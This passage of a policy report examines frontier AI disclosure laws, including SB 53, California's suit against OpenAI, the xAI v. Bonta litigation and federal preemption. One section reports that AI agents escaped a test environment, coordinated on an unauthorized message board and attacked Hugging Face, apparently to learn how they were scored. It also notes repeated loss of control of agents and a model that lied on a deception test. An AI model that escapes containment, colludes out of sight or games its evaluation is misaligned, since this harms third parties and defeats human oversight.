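| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | Safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk | OpenAI released the model without them | The wording was "ambiguous", and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods |
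| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think (February) | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Google published none, although the model scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | Evaluations of the older model applied, and Google had run additional ones |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (June to September) | A risk tier, from one to three, in each of four categories | The system cards contain no tiers | OpenAI is "confident" that it complies with SB 53 |

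The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the meaning of one passage in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. According to Fortune (2026), the company conceded that the wording was ambiguous but rejected the Midas Project's reading. Gallagher adds that OpenAI had no robust way to measure whether a model could work alone for long periods, the condition that would have triggered the safeguards. Nobody had the authority to decide which reading was correct before the release.

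The missing risk tiers are a simpler case. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) explains that OpenAI instead graded the three models under its older Preparedness Framework. That framework has no category for loss of control, which is one of the four in the new document. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. The attorney general therefore has good reason to ask where the loss-of-control assessment is.

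Specific promises are easier to check. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score exceeded it.

These cases partly support the hopeful view, since a small nonprofit found possible breaches by reading public documents. They also support the sceptics' point that a check happens only if an outsider decides to make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because companies publish little and nobody has standardized the audits.

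Most of the information the state holds about incidents is not public. Its first yearly summary is not due until 2027, so the public has no official count of the incidents that companies reported in 2026. In their November review, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still had to decide how to sort incoming incident information, and concluded that the state needed to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents.

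### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it days later.

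This looks like the kind of event a law on catastrophic AI risk should bring to officials' attention, but the state said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the four kinds of incident the law covers require actual harm, and the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, excludes tests designed to provoke deception. Goyal and colleagues attribute the gap to this narrow wording.

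Exempting tests is sensible because developers provoke bad behaviour in thousands of experiments, and reports on all of them would make the serious cases hard to find. That reason no longer applies once an experiment reaches another company's computers. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

No report was mandatory, so the public depended on what the two companies disclosed and on one outside inquiry, by METR. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI denied them access to the main model and could redact any non-public information from their report.

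Even on these terms, METR found in its August report that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. But an inquiry into seven questions about one event cannot show how often such events happen. According to the complaint, OpenAI later told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how many of those episodes were serious. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

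### Published promises in court

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so the case may still involve SB 53. The older laws also let the state seek a court order changing how OpenAI operates, whereas SB 53 provides only for civil penalties.

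The case relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments. The attorney general alleges that these were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that experts doubted whether OpenAI had put in place the safeguards it had promised for large-scale internal use. So public promises can become evidence, as supporters of disclosure hoped. But the state could have used any public assurance this way, including one that no law required. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

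The incident has had more effect on proposed rules than on enforcement of existing ones. In August OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November California published recommendations that go much further. Under them, the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing from training to deployment, widen incident reporting and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

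Lawmakers got the kind of evidence that SB 53 is meant to produce for later laws, but SB 53 did not require anyone to report the incident that influenced lawmakers most.

### Four months of enforcement in Europe

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. The clearest change since then has been in the number of training-data summaries. The AI Accountability Lab counted about twice as many in early December as in August, though some of the increase may come from new models and a longer search rather than enforcement.

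Progress on safety is harder to follow from outside. Developers that signed the code of practice must send the AI Office each update to their safety frameworks, so officials may know much more than the public. But neither the code nor SB 53 requires a company to identify every changed commitment when it describes a revision.

European rules seem to have influenced what OpenAI publishes. The four categories in its Frontier Governance Framework are cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four that the EU's code singles out. CSIS found large-scale manipulation in the European rules but in none of the US bills it compared, so OpenAI's promise to assess manipulation is more likely a response to the EU's rules than to California's. However, its system cards contain no tier for manipulation.

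### Better information and changed conduct

The new legal frameworks and the additional European summaries modestly improve public information. They let outsiders ask a company about a particular missing test or dataset. California's training-data law has achieved less. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found the first disclosures too vague to change how companies train their models.

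Most of the evidence that companies have changed their conduct concerns paperwork. They now write documents for regulators and keep records of revisions, and Anthropic appears to promise less under the law than it does voluntarily. The 2025 framework scores predate the law, so they show neither kind of change. The Hugging Face inquiry improved public knowledge, but OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily, so it is not evidence for mandatory disclosure.

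None of these findings shows that a developer ran an extra test or delayed a release because of SB 53. This is limited evidence against the law, because companies make such decisions internally and the summaries of internal risks that might reveal them are confidential.

### When disclosure worked in other fields

Older disclosure rules have a mixed record. Since the late 1990s, US law has required water suppliers to give customers a yearly report on water quality, including any breaches of legal limits. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers and estimated that larger ones, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44% as a result. Most households cannot switch to another water company, so the reports probably worked more through embarrassment and political pressure than lost sales.

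Disclosure can also make things worse. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart-bypass surgery so that patients could choose better hospitals. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons and hospitals responded partly by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. An AI developer could similarly protect its record by choosing easier tests or not looking for a dangerous ability. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure at Anthropic.

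One famous success of required disclosure did not hold up when it was re-examined. Jin and Leslie (2003) linked hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants to a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used better data and found the same apparent improvement in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised illness across the region just before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so the later fall was mostly a return to normal.

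In *Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of many such policies, Fung, Graham and Weil concluded that disclosure works best when the information fits into decisions people already make, and when the company notices their reaction and has a reason to respond. Frontier frameworks meet the first condition poorly. A water report compares a measurement with a legal limit, but in a frontier framework the company chooses both the limit and the tests readers have to use to judge it. California's proposed baseline standards would give readers a limit the company did not choose.

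## Legal limits: trade secrets, compelled speech and federal override of state laws

A stricter disclosure law could fail in court, or a federal statute could displace it. The US Constitution limits what a government can make a company reveal or say, and Congress can override ("preempt") state laws on the same subject. xAI is suing over AB 2013, California's training-data law, on constitutional grounds. Members of Congress have proposed both a broad federal override and a narrow one.

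### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January the company asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop California from enforcing the law until the case ended. It said enforcement would "gut the AI industry" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026).

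One of xAI's claims rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. The company argues that its choice of training data is a trade secret and that publishing it would destroy the secret's value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Monsanto had given the government test data on its pesticides. The Court found that it had a claim over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted after Congress had warned that officials might publish it.

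That reasoning helps xAI with its older models. PPC Land notes that AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, even those no longer in regular use. A company may therefore have chosen the data for an older model before it knew it would have to describe them, unlike a developer that starts a model now. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks this lack of notice could strengthen the claim.

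xAI can also point to *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredients public. But that law required a list for each brand, in order of quantity, which is much closer to a recipe than AB 2013's "high-level summary". OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries without evident harm. If California accepts such general summaries, Sokhansanj argues, xAI would probably have to show why its own would give away more.

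xAI also claims that AB 2013 is too vague. The Fourteenth Amendment requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what it demands, and the statute does not say how detailed a summary must be. This claim is hard to reconcile with the trade-secret claim, since a company that can't tell how much detail the law requires will struggle to prove that it must disclose a secret. xAI's best answer is that the uncertainty itself does harm, because a company risks a lawsuit if it discloses too little and can't take the information back if it discloses too much.

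xAI's free speech claim has the widest consequences. The First Amendment protects companies from some orders to speak as well as from censorship, and xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak. Sokhansanj warns that if courts accepted this theory, it would also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and many disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental law.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in early March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. On trade secrets, the company had argued that training data are valuable in general, without identifying a dataset or method of its own that the law would expose. He also accepted that customers could use facts about training data to judge a model. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* calls this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law, but refusing an injunction does not settle whether the law is valid, and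 the case continues.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and called the judge's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The court scheduled oral argument for 18 November. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision before the end of 2026.

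xAI and California disagree about whether a training-data summary is commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely. In the trial court, xAI argued that the lenient test for required disclosures should apply only when a disclosure prevents deceptive advertising or the speech proposes a sale. A summary on a developer's website arguably does neither. California replied in July that the information helps people choose between models and is therefore "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A supporting brief filed that month, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech has never been limited to offers of sale.

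The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that the public needs this information as citizens as well as consumers, because AI systems increasingly shape what people read. That is a good reason to pass such a law, but it may not help in court, because the more a disclosure matters to public debate, the more easily xAI can deny that it is ordinary product information.

### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

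A state can require a company to disclose facts about its product, such as the calories in a packaged food, but it normally can't require the company to print the state's opinions, such as its view of sugar. The leading case on factual disclosures is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to mention that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government can require a business to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the rule reasonably serves a legitimate purpose and is not unduly burdensome.

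The Supreme Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had ordered pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The notice was accurate, but it described someone else's services and concerned a controversial subject. Many laws fail when the test does not apply, because the government then needs a stronger reason for its rule and a closer fit between the rule and that reason.

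Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 are closer to AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would reveal their views on contentious issues. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of exposing children to harmful material. It objected that California was using the assessments to make companies judge which speech was harmful, but suggested that compulsory reports on other kinds of risk might be lawful.

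### The climate-disclosure ruling

On 9 November 2026, nine days before the date set for xAI's argument, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the result:

| Required report | Companies covered | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys | More than $1 billion in annual revenue | California may require it |
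| Indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers | The same | Probably unconstitutional |
| Financial risks from climate change, every two years | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Probably unconstitutional |

The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and California business groups had sued to block both laws (Stempel, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, 2026). The Chamber called the outcome a victory, while Bonta's office and the Environmental Defense Fund defended the laws (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). The ruling is preliminary, so California could still win on the paused reports later.

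The result roughly fits the line between facts and opinions. A company can work out its direct emissions from fuel bills and electricity meters, but to report on financial risk it has to predict how a changing climate will affect its business. Indirect emissions, in the middle row of the table, fit less neatly. They are also reported as a number, but a company has to estimate much of it from assumptions about other people's conduct. A disclosure therefore may not count as an uncontroversial fact just because it is expressed in figures.

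### A dataset list, a risk assessment and an audit report

Courts have not settled how these cases apply to frontier AI, so the comparisons here are analysis and not established law.

A list of datasets most resembles the report on direct emissions. The developer knows which datasets it used and can name one, such as Common Crawl, without expressing an opinion. The compelled-speech objection is therefore weak, but the trade-secret objection gets stronger as the list gets more detailed. Describing the data only as "public websites" reveals almost nothing, while listing every site and its share of the data could save a competitor months of work. The work-by-work notices that the CLEAR Act would require fall between these two levels of detail. Applying the requirement to models already on the market would invite the argument that partly succeeded for Monsanto.

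A risk assessment is more exposed to a compelled-speech challenge because it resembles the paused financial-risk report. The risk summaries that SB 53 requires mix facts, such as "the model took control of the test network in seven of ten attempts", with judgements, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable". California could argue that each company chooses its own thresholds and that the law never requires a company to call its model dangerous. It could also rely on *NetChoice*, since the risk of a cyberattack does not depend on which opinions people read. But the same is true of climate risk, and the panel still paused those reports.

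Lawmakers could reduce the compelled-speech risk by requiring more facts and fewer conclusions. Developers would report the name of each test, the number of attempts, the scores and the safeguards in place, and leave the overall judgement to the reader. This would also make the reports easier to compare. Sending the assessment to officials in confidence would reduce the risk less, because the reports in *NetChoice* also went only to the state, on request. Incident reports should be safer than either, since they mostly describe what happened and when.

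An audit report raises a different problem, because the developer must publish someone else's judgement of it. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped California from making a utility put a newsletter from a group that criticized it in its billing envelopes. Supporters of AI audits can answer that public companies have published their accountants' opinions for decades. Some audit findings are also fairly factual, such as that a developer skipped a promised test. Calling its safeguards inadequate is much less factual, especially under the FRONTIER Act, which requires the verifier to weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

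The Massachusetts amendment largely avoids the compelled speech problem because the evaluators publish the report themselves. The developer has to open its records but does not have to repeat a conclusion it rejects.

These limits apply to Congress as well as the states. A federal law that overrode SB 53 and required the same risk summaries would face the same compelled-speech objection.

### One national rule or state experiments

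*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of laws has been costly and confusing for other digital technologies. The strictest large state can also in practice set the rule for people in other states, who never voted for its legislators.

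Supporters of state laws argue that states have acted and Congress has not. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objects to leaving oversight with a federal government that has "repeatedly failed" to pass meaningful protections. States can also learn from each other's laws. After the Hugging Face attack exposed the gaps in SB 53's definition of an incident, other legislatures could write a better one. A national rule with the same gaps would have applied everywhere until Congress amended it.

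Congress has options between these positions. It could set minimum protections for AI that states can exceed, as it does with the minimum wage. This would give every state basic protection but would not give developers the single rule they want. Congress could also let a company satisfy state law by meeting an equivalent federal duty, as Illinois already allows. That would remove duplicate paperwork without ending the state's authority.

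The president has much less power than Congress to override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 sought to discourage these laws, partly by withholding federal funds. Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order, according to Sen. Murphy's office. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about a president acting alone, but an agency can sometimes override state law, though only with authority from Congress.

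Even without a federal statute, a company could still argue that a state law places too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. The business groups made this claim against the climate laws. In 2023, the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states.

### The broad override in the Great American AI Act

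Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). States would have kept control over how people and businesses use AI. In exchange, the draft would have required the largest developers to undergo federal audits.

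The override went well beyond laws on catastrophic risk. A document from Trahan's office said it would displace AB 2013 and part of AB 1008, a California privacy law, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites Roll Call. Creators would have lost the training-data summaries that AB 2013 requires, and the audits they got in return would have covered dangers unrelated to copyright. Accounts differ on whether the draft would also override state frontier safety laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override laws such as Illinois's SB 315, but that is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on state laws about developing models.

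House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

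The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models, which became the FRONTIER Act (Capitol Releases). They narrowed the override of state laws to the catastrophic-risk issues that the bill regulates. That addressed the central concern of the consumer group Public Knowledge, which now supports the bill, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

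Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage it, and reports of safety incidents to government bodies. The likely effect on existing state duties would be:

| State duty | Where it applies | Likely effect |
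|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | California, New York, Illinois | Ends |
| Summarize catastrophic-risk assessments | California, New York, Illinois | Ends |
| Publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses | California, New York, Illinois | Probably survives, unless a court links these facts to catastrophic risk |
| Report critical safety incidents | California, New York, Illinois | Ends |
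| Hire an outside auditor every year | Illinois | Ends |
| Register and name major owners | New York, Illinois | Unclear |
| Protect employees who report dangers | California, Illinois | Survives |
| Publish a training-data summary | California (AB 2013) | Survives |

AB 2013 survives because the clause covers information about training only where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. The employee protections survive because the clause covers disclosures and reports by a developer, not by its staff. These protections would become more important because the FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protections. It is unclear whether registration survives, because a list of owners contains no information about risk, but the clause includes "registration" among the approvals that a state may not require in connection with developing a model.

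The table is based on the assumption that the clause displaces existing laws, but the word "new" makes this uncertain. If "new" means passed after the federal act, all three frontier laws would remain in force and developers would have a fourth set of rules to follow. "New" could also mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, and states could then keep requirements that match the federal ones but not stricter ones. A court would probably apply the clause to existing laws, because it forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such laws and the sponsors say they want uniform national standards. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the laws it means to displace.

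Under that reading, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework rules up to a year before the federal ones began. Nothing in section 9 delays the override, but developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. Adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect would close this gap.

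The override is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no end date. It would also block some of the strongest proposals for outside checks, including the Massachusetts evaluations, New York's A. 11636 and the embedded evaluators in California's ASSURE Act. But state attorneys general could sue under the federal act, and states could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, such as the unfair-competition and nuisance laws in California's case against OpenAI. The bill also preserves state rules on children's safety, on the use of AI by businesses and individuals, and on government purchasing.

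The clause does not expressly stop a state from setting safety standards. A state could apparently require developers to keep dangerous models isolated from the internet, because that rule does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, though the state would then struggle to check whether developers complied. A developer could also argue that the rule conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole. Courts sometimes strike down state laws on that ground even when the federal statute does not mention them. California's baseline standards, proposed in November, could therefore lead to years of litigation under this bill.

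### The bill's prospects

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The reaction to the June draft suggests that a new bill would need a narrow override of state laws to win Democratic votes. Trump could still veto it. He told foreign leaders in November that his administration opposes "any form of robust regulation".
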